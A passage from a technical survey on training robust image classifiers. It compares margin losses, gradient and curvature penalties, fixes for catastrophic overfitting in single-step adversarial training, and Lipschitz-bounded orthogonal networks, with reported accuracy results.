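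A single ambiguous or mislabelled image can determine the minimum margin, and maximising the average margin can produce a boundary that separates the classes badly. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, the average signed ℓ2 distance to the boundary is largest when the weight vector points from one class mean to the other, even if that boundary misclassifies many images.

Most later methods count margins only up to a cap, so that training does not keep increasing the margins of images that are already safe. The cap has an effect only if some margins exceed it. Elsayed and colleagues set γ between 5,000 and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, while the average linearised margin at the input was only about 100 after margin training and 70 after ordinary training. The hinge at the input therefore stayed active for a typical image, and the loss in effect rewarded a larger average margin. MMA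 is less sensitive to its cap, d_max. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy from 88.59% to 84.36% and raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.42% to 47.18%.

### Weight decay and effective margin regularisation

Since larger weights can lower the cross-entropy without enlarging the margin, weight decay is an obvious and cheap remedy. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, tested how far it goes. They also tested large-margin softmax, a version of the cross-entropy that demands a larger angle between an image's features and the weights of the wrong classes. Their own method penalises

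Σⱼ ‖∇fⱼ(x)‖₂²,

the sum of the squared lengths of all the logit gradients. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the quantity that Hoffman and colleagues had penalised before. The new element is the explanation of why it should enlarge the margin. The cross-entropy pushes the logit margin up, the penalty stops the network from achieving this by scaling the logits, and the ratio of the two has to grow instead.

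The effective margin, reported as an average, is the linearised ℓ2 margin to the closest rival class. The results below are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps at ε = 0.031.

| Training | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD | Effective margin on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 83.00% | 0.50% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 82.10% | 0.68% | 0.30 |
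| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.77% | 4.19% | 0.41 |
| Effective margin regularisation | 0.0005 | 69.78% | 16.37% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0001 | 63.59% | 32.58% | 1.03 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 62.79% | 33.41% | 1.08 |

Stronger weight decay enlarges the margin, but a hundredfold increase raised robustness by less than four points and lowered clean accuracy by 27. Weight decay limits the size of every weight, including those that do not make the logits sensitive to the pixels. The penalty on the logit gradients raised robustness more, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, but reached only half the robustness of adversarial training.

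On MNIST, with a fully connected network and ε = 0.1, the best accuracy under 20 PGD steps was 48.41% with weight decay, 60.59% with large-margin softmax, 87.56% with effective margin regularisation and 92.62% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, large-margin softmax gave almost the same results as ordinary training, but the convolutional network converged only when Liu and Chan set the margin parameter to 1, which makes the loss essentially ordinary cross-entropy. The evidence that large-margin softmax falls short therefore comes only from MNIST, while the finding about weight decay holds on both datasets.

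For larger networks, the penalty replaces the sum with the gradient of a single weighted average of the logits, with more weight on likelier classes. This takes one extra gradient instead of one per class. These networks were tested with AutoAttack only when the penalty was combined with adversarial training. On a 34-layer wide residual network at 8/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.31% to 52.20% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.35% to 85.74%. Added to TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.73% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The results without adversarial training come only from PGD, which overestimated the robustness of MMA and of the linearised margin loss.

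## Penalising the curvature of the loss around each image

A gradient penalty flattens the loss at the training image, but an attacker can move a distance ε away from it. If the gradient grows quickly over that distance, the loss can still rise far enough to change the predicted class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss of their Swin transformers departs from a straight line near 10,000 ImageNet images. The average departure was 3.55 × 10⁻³ after ordinary training, 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ with the gradient penalty and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ after adversarial training. The gradient penalty removes most of the curvature as a side effect, but adversarial training leaves less than half as much. A regulariser could target the curvature directly.

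### How curvature limits the margin

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, bounded the margin in terms of both the gradient and the curvature. They considered a network with two classes and approximated its loss near an image x by

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the input gradient and H the Hessian. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to reach the decision boundary, κ the largest eigenvalue of H, and u the direction that belongs to κ. The shortest change r* that causes an error then satisfies

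(‖g‖/κ)·( √(1 + 2κc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/κ)·( √(1 + 2κc/(g·u)²) − 1 ).

Each bound comes from solving a quadratic equation for r. A change of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½κr², and setting this equal to c gives the lower bound. An attacker who moves a distance r along u, in whichever direction the loss slopes upwards, raises it by exactly |g·u|r + ½κr², and setting this equal to c gives the upper bound.

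The table shows both bounds for ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5.

| Curvature κ | Margin at least | Margin at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The gradient at the image is the same in every row, but the margin more than halves as κ rises from 0 to 8. At κ = 8, reducing the gradient to zero would give a margin of only √(2c/κ) = 0.5, whereas removing the curvature and keeping the gradient would give a margin of at least 1.

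Low curvature is not enough either, since a straight but steep loss has a margin of only about c/‖g‖. The result is therefore consistent with Goodfellow's view that linearity makes networks fragile, because a steep slope already makes the margin small and curvature reduces it further.

The bounds hold for the quadratic approximation, not for the network itself. This approximation overestimates the margin for images that a network classifies confidently, so the lower bound is not a certificate. The two bounds coincide when g points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between g and u was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

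### The effect of adversarial training on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images. In the ordinary network a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller.

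The lower curvature also narrowed the gap in accuracy between one-step and 20-step attacks. At ε = 4/255, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20 PGD steps. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9% respectively. When the loss is nearly linear, one step finds most of the errors that 20 steps find.

The lower curvature might have been a by-product of adversarial training and not the reason for its success. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE, a regulariser that lowers the curvature without training on adversarial examples.

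### Comparing the gradient at two points

The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Estimating it well would take many directions per image. Since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point along the corresponding directions, CURE uses a single direction:

1. Compute the input gradient g at the image x.
2. Set z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂, a vector of length 1.
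3. Compute the input gradient again at x + hz.
4. Add λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂² to the cross-entropy.
5. Backpropagate to the weights through both gradients and update.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for 20 epochs with Adam. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and set λ to 4 for the 18-layer network and 8 for a wide residual network.

The pixel scale is worth checking before reusing this value of h. The paper gives a range of 0 to 255, on which a step of length 1.5 moves each of the 3,072 values by only 0.027. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h moves each value by 6.9/255, close to the ε of 8/255 used in the tests. The 0 to 1 scale better fits the paper's stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood rather than at a single point.

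The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, but it also requires double backpropagation. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured about 500 seconds per epoch for CURE, the same as for adversarial training with three PGD steps and five times as long as ordinary training. CURE therefore saves time because its fine-tuning is short, or when it is compared with adversarial training that uses many attack steps.

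### Curvature in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, the Hessian at a single image does not capture the kinks where two linear regions meet, so it can be tiny even when the loss bends sharply nearby.

Suppose the loss along some direction is flat up to a distance of 0.01 and then rises with slope 10. At the image, both the gradient and the second derivative are zero. The gradient does not change over a step of h = 0.005, but it changes by 10 over h = 0.03. So for a ReLU network, "curvature" means the change in the gradient over a chosen distance, and a step that is too short misses changes in slope that an attacker can reach.

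Even with a suitable step, the squared difference between the gradients doesn't depend on where the kink lies between the two points. In the example, it is always 100. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the slope, but moving the kink outwards has no effect on the penalty until the kink passes the second point. This is another reason to use a smooth activation, which also made a large difference to the gradient penalty. Comparing values of the loss avoids this problem. At a distance of 0.03, the loss in the example is 0.2 above its linear approximation, and this gap shrinks steadily as the kink moves outwards.

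### Penalising the largest departure from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, based their local linearity regulariser, LLR, on this gap. They define

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |.

Adding and subtracting the linear term shows that no permitted δ can change the loss by more than

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

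This bound needs no quadratic approximation. It holds exactly, but only if γ is the true maximum, and training merely estimates γ with a few gradient steps. The training objective is

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the change with the largest gap. To find it, the algorithm starts from a random δ within ε and takes a few projected gradient steps that increase the gap. LLR therefore runs an attack during training, but one that looks for bends in the loss instead of misclassifications.

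Penalising γ also limits the gradient. If p is the probability of the correct class, Qin and colleagues show that

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p)·(γ(ε, x) + e) ),

where e is the error of a quadratic model of the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.02 and negligible e, the linear term can change the loss by at most 0.21. The bound works because the cross-entropy curves as the logits change, so it cannot be both steep and straight around an image that the network classifies correctly. On badly misclassified images p is small and the bound is weak. In practice the additional gradient term helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

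Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), because the argument requires a smooth loss. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods, using softplus in each, and attacked the networks at ε = 8/255. The untargeted attack raises the highest wrong logit above the correct one, and the multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
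|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training is slightly ahead of LLR under the weaker attack but three points behind it under the stronger one. A stronger attack gains little over a weaker one when the loss is nearly linear around the image.

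On ImageNet, a 152-layer network trained with LLR at ε = 4/255 reached 72.70% clean accuracy and 47.00% robust accuracy, compared with 69.20% and 39.70% for adversarial training. LLR needed two attack steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The robust accuracies come from the untargeted attack on 1,000 images, because running the multi-targeted attack over a thousand classes would have taken days. At ε = 16/255 the advantage disappeared, with LLR reaching 51.2% clean and 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with 64.1% and 6.3% for an adversarially trained network.

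### The claims of parity under AutoAttack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the robustness from CURE as "on par with adversarial training". Qin and colleagues claimed to match the best results on CIFAR-10 and exceed them on ImageNet. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks from both groups. The table also lists two adversarially trained networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one that Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2020. All results are for ε = 8/255.

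| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy first reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 18-layer residual network | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, wide residual network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR, wide residual network | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry | 87.14% | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, Rice | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

CURE's claim was overstated even on its original results, where the wide network was 4.4 points behind Mądry's in robust accuracy and about four points behind in clean accuracy. AutoAttack widened the robustness gap to 5.5 points. Lowering the curvature does make a network robust, since an ordinary one keeps no accuracy at this ε, but CURE does not match adversarial training on either measure. Some of the deficit came from the original recipe. Qin's version of CURE, with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule,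 reached 45.51% under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 37.57% for the published network.

LLR's result held up because Qin and colleagues had already used a very strong attack, with many restarts. Their network is 8.8 points more robust than Mądry's, with nearly the same clean accuracy. By 2020, however, adversarial training had matched it, so the CIFAR-10 result now supports only the claim that LLR performs as well as adversarial training. The ImageNet result rests on a weaker test. LLR compared better under the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, but this may not hold for ImageNet's thousand classes.

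### Networks built for low curvature

CURE and LLR reduce curvature only around the training images. Srinivas and colleagues instead built networks whose layers limit it everywhere. They first changed the definition, because shrinking a function shrinks its gradient and its Hessian alike without making it any straighter. Their normalised curvature is

C(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖g‖₂ + a small constant),

where ‖H‖₂ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Within a quadratic approximation, a change of length r alters the loss by at most about r‖g‖(1 + rC), so a robust network needs both a small gradient and a small C.

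A network's normalised curvature has an upper bound that adds up the contributions of its layers. Each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by how much the earlier layers can amplify a change. Linear layers have no curvature, which leaves the activations. Srinivas and colleagues use a centred softplus,

s(x) = (1/β)·log( (1 + e^(βx))/2 ),

whose normalised curvature never exceeds β. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Ordinary softplus would diverge at small β, because its value at zero is (log 2)/β and stacking layers makes it larger. Each layer learns its own β, and a penalty on the sum of these values pushes the network towards linearity. Further constraints limit how much the convolutions and batch normalisation amplify.

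They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with PGD under small ℓ2 changes.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 = 0.1 | PGD, ℓ2 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
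| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Reducing the normalised curvature to a quarter hardly improved robustness while the gradient stayed large. The gradient penalty improved it far more, and adding low curvature raised it by another 4.6 points at the larger attack size. Curvature control is therefore more useful alongside a gradient penalty than in place of one. Training with both took about 350 seconds per epoch, compared with 500 for adversarial training.

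These attacks were very small, though. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, almost nine times the largest size tested here. Curvature matters more over longer distances, so the combination might do relatively better against larger attacks, but it might also fail. Without AutoAttack results at a standard ε, near-parity with adversarial training has been shown only for tiny changes.

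Later work has extended the idea without settling this question. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a global bound on curvature that can be used both as a penalty and to certify a minimum margin. If no layer can amplify a change, the bound is a sum over the layers. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) penalises how fast the higher derivatives grow, but its experiments use only a two-dimensional toy problem and MNIST. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activations with low curvature largely prevent the loss of robustness on test images that often occurs late in adversarial training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures curvature with respect to the weights rather than the pixels.

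### Stopping single-step adversarial training from collapsing

Curvature penalties can also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Training on one-step examples would avoid most of the computation PGD requires, but it often fails suddenly. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of attack steps and tested them with the multi-targeted attack. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% robust accuracy, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps had 45.91%, 46.03% and 46.14%. The linearity gap γ was around 10 for the first two and around 0.1 for the others. When they penalised this gap instead, two steps were enough to reach 44.50% robust accuracy.

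Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. One-step training measures the loss only at the end of a single large step. A network can therefore have a low loss there but a high loss closer to the image, where PGD's smaller steps will find it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) showed this pattern by attacking a collapsed network with single steps of different lengths. The network, trained at 8/255, classified images well after a step of 6/255 but badly after a step of 2/255.

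In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the collapse coincides with a sudden loss of local linearity, even in a network with a single convolutional layer. One filter in that network caused most of the nonlinearity, and setting it to zero raised the cosine between the gradients at nearby points from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. Their penalty, GradAlign, is one minus the cosine between the gradients at the image and at a random point within ε. It prevents the collapse but requires double backpropagation.

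Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided this cost with a penalty called ELLE that uses only values of the loss. For each image, it draws two random points a and b within ε and a random α between 0 and 1, and penalises

( ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) )².

The expression is zero when the loss is linear between a and b. For a smooth network, the quantity inside the square is approximately −½α(1 − α) times the second derivative along b − a, so the penalty reduces curvature without computing gradients with respect to the pixels. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0 and switches the penalty on when the linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average. The penalty then decays until the next spike.

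Training took 5.06 minutes with plain one-step examples, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's drawback is that it uses more memory, because it needs three additional forward passes per image. The next table compares ten-step adversarial training with single-step methods that encourage linearity, all on CIFAR-10. The LLR version in the table uses a random δ instead of searching for the worst one.

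| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random δ | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| PGD, ten steps | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

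The penalties prevent the collapse but do not give the full benefit of training with a stronger attack. The best ones come within about two and a half points of PGD training at 8/255, but are more than six points behind at 16/255.

The penalty can be a disadvantage when training is not at risk of collapse. After 200 epochs of training at ε = 8/255, a wide network trained with ELLE had 39.41% accuracy under PGD, while one trained with N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before the single step, had 41.86%. At 26/255, N-FGSM collapsed to zero and ELLE kept 14.25%. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also notes that noise fails at larger ε, where linearity penalties help but require more computation.

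### Retests and alternatives from 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a controlled comparison, has since cast doubt on ELLE's reliability. Pan and Yao trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, using three random seeds for each. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. With only three runs, a spread this large means that at least one almost completely collapsed. The average accuracy under 50 PGD steps was still 47.19%, so evaluation with PGD missed most of the failure. The benchmark uses 100 epochs and strong label smoothing, which changes the scale of the loss, and a different λ might have prevented the collapse. But having to tune the penalty carefully for each training recipe makes it much less attractive as a low-compute safeguard.

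GradAlign was stable at 47.99%, but took 5,612 seconds. PGD training with weights averaged over many updates took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49%. On TinyImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training, so using a single step saved no time.

Other single-step methods now do better without an explicit linearity penalty. The best in the benchmark reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack in less than half the time of PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the attack step and reports 49.62% with the benchmark's recipe, using 1.42 times the compute of plain one-step training. With the ordinary sign step, training with the same recipe collapsed on one of three seeds.

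Teymourian and colleagues use curvature to control the attack instead of penalising it. One-step training already computes the input gradient g before the step, and the weight update can supply the gradient g′ at the adversarial example at almost no extra cost. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, sets the maximum step size for the next batch to

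0.02 / (1 − sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁),

with a cap of 2ε. If the loss is straight, g′ equals g, the denominator approaches zero and the step reaches the cap. If g′ has nothing in common with g, the step shrinks to 0.02, or about 5/255. The method averages the ratio over past batches and draws a random step for each pixel value, from zero up to this maximum.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step for almost all of training, so the loss rarely became curved enough to require a correction. PathMNIST, a set of medical images, was much harder. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 1.90%, while SORA, with the same settings as on CIFAR-10, reached 35.54% and a clean accuracy of 84.88%. Local linearity may not be necessary to avoid the collapse, since *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that high linearity might be sufficient in a simple network but was not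 required.

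## Bounding how much each layer can amplify a change

With a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, the logit margin of any image can be used to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the prediction. Penalties that act only near the training images don't provide such a proof. Researchers can now build large networks with these proofs, but the networks are much less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and the proofs cover only very small changes.

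### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm and classifies an image correctly with logit margin m. A change δ to the image changes the vector of logits by some Δ, with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The lead of the correct class y over a rival j then changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers,

|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2·‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖₂.

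Every rival starts at least m behind, so the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L).

For example, a network with L = 1 might give the correct class a logit of 0.9 and its closest rival 0.5. The logit margin is 0.4, so no change to the input shorter than 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283 can cause an error. With L = 2 and the same logits, the guaranteed distance would be only 0.141. These distances are almost exactly 72/255 and 36/255, standard values of ε in this research. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation to certify networks that earlier methods could not handle.

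The certified robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with m > √2·L·ε. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under an attack. Randomised smoothing is a separate approach that takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for noisy copies of the image. It gives only a probabilistic guarantee and, according to *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), can require 100,000 samples per image.

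The logit margin means little without a known L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit margin of 0.34. Its margin was thirty times smaller, but its guaranteed distance was more than three times the distance at which the ResNet failed. For the ResNet's margin to vanish so quickly, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07) ≈ 103.

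### The penalty in Parseval networks

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it using the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix W. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, added a penalty for each hidden layer,

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every input. (If W has fewer rows than columns, WWᵀ takes the place of WᵀW.)

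Minimising this penalty fully after every weight update would take too long, so training takes a single step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This update changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which moves it towards 1. With the β of 0.0003 used on CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 falls only to 1.998. Brau and colleagues note that a much larger β turns the update into a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. That algorithm maps σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which takes a singular value from 0.5 to 0.999 in four rounds. Exact orthogonality is computationally demanding because every layer needs several rounds after every training step.

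Convolutional networks need two further changes. A convolution applies its filters to overlapping patches, so with 3-by-3 filters the same input value can enter nine products. This can triple the length of a change, so the layer has to divide its output by 3 to compensate. Residual networks also add a block's input to its output. Even if the block doesn't amplify changes, this sum can double them, and twelve such blocks in a row could amplify a change 4,096-fold. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

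Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. The attack sizes below are percentages of the image's length.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Change of 0.6% | Change of 1% | Change of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Orthogonality penalty only | 95.82% | 88.56% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| Penalty and weighted averages | 96.28% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
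| One-step adversarial training | 95.49% | 88.90% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| One-step adversarial training, penalty and weighted averages | 96.08% | 90.05% | 86.89% | 84.53% |

The full method raised clean accuracy, which few defences do, and improved robustness by a few points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at a change of 1% rose more, from 44.62% to 55.41%. But the attack was weak. In the tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes, DeepFool fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average change of 1.2%, whereas here the ordinary network was still 67% accurate at 2.2%. The adversarially trained networks were also trained on the same one-step attack used to test them. These results therefore don't show how Parseval networks would perform under PGD or AutoAttack.

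The penalty also keeps singular values at or below 1 only approximately. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes it as ensuring this bound, but that is true only if the penalty reaches exactly zero. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1, but small deviations multiply across layers. If the largest singular value in each of 28 layers is 1.02, the product is 1.7, and at 1.1 it is 14. A valid certificate would have to use that product instead of 1.

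A recent method has the same weakness in a stronger form. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies classifiers that map an image to an embedding vector and choose the class of the closest learned prototype. The distances to the prototypes give a radius r around the embedding within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. If the embedding network amplifies changes near the image by a factor of at most L, the same guarantee holds within r/L of the image. To keep L low, training adds Gaussian noise to the images and penalises the network when it amplifies the noise too much.

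On MNIST, a prototype classifier trained this way kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while all networks without the Lipschitz penalty essentially collapsed. But random noise seldom points in the direction that a network amplifies most. If a network amplifies changes along only one direction of a 784-pixel digit, typical noise reveals about 1/28 of that amplification. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

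### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the constant is still 1 but the bound is above a million. A certified radius computed from this bound would be too small by the same factor.

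Capping every layer's amplification at 1 prevents the bound from growing, but the network may shrink its signals. Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides W by its largest singular value, estimated with the power method. If the other singular values are around 0.5, ten layers reduce most changes to about a thousandth of their size. The bound of 1 is then valid but far too loose, the logit margins are tiny, and the training gradients vanish.

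Convolutions made this worse, because early methods bounded the singular values of the reshaped filters instead of those of the convolution. Dividing by 3 is necessary for some 3-by-3 convolutions, but a filter that copies its centre pixel doesn't amplify anything. Dividing that filter by 3 makes its output a third of its input, and ten such layers leave 1/59,049 of the input.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. Every singular value is 1, so it doesn't matter which directions line up, and a chain of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the same as the bound. ReLU, however, erases part of the signal whenever it sets a unit to zero, so many certified networks use MaxMin instead, which takes two values and outputs the larger and then the smaller. MaxMin only reorders its inputs, so no part of a small change is lost.

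### Building orthogonality into a convolution

A layer can be orthogonal by construction if training adjusts a free matrix B and a fixed formula converts B into the weights. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use

A = B − Bᵀ and Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It follows that xᵀAx = 0 for every x, so if (I + A)x = 0, then 0 = xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖², and x must be zero. The inverse in the formula therefore always exists. Transposing swaps I + A and I − A, which gives

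QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

because the two middle factors commute. For a two-by-two A with 0.5 and −0.5 off the diagonal, Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Gradient descent can change B freely and the layer remains orthogonal.

Writing a convolution as one large matrix and inverting it would be far too slow. The Fourier transform breaks the problem into small pieces. For an image whose edges wrap around, convolution in the frequency domain multiplies the vector of channels at each frequency by its own small matrix. One forward pass works as follows:

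1. Pad the filters to the size of the image and take the Fourier transform of the filters and the input.
2. At each frequency, subtract from the filter matrix its conjugate transpose, the complex version of Bᵀ, to get A.
3. Apply (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ to the channel vector at that frequency.
4. Transform the result back into an image.

The Fourier transform preserves lengths when suitably scaled, so the whole convolution is orthogonal if every small matrix also preserves lengths. A layer with 64 channels and 32-by-32 inputs needs 1,024 inversions of 64-by-64 matrices. The method cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, and it does not work directly with strides, where a layer skips positions to shrink the image. Trockman and Kolter instead move neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which shrinks the image without losing information.

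Later methods changed the formula. Skew orthogonal convolutions use the exponential of A, which is also orthogonal, but they cut off its infinite series after a few terms. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, note that this truncation can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. Another method needs a matrix square root, and they found that its approximation could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own formula is

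W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. It reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest alone, so lengths do not change. There is no series to truncate, and the smaller V saves time and memory. The network they built from these layers is BRONet.

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) reduced the overhead further with a library of orthogonal convolutions that supports strides and makes training on ImageNet only about 10% slower. The library subtracts the average activation but does not use batch normalisation, which also divides by the spread of the activations and can therefore amplify a change by a large factor when that spread is small.

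### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

Instead of converting free parameters into an orthogonal matrix on every pass, an optimiser can start from an orthogonal W and move only through other orthogonal matrices. These form a curved surface, or manifold, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and η the learning rate, a suitable update is

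S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, W ← W·exp(−ηS).

S is skew-symmetric, so exp(−ηS) is orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

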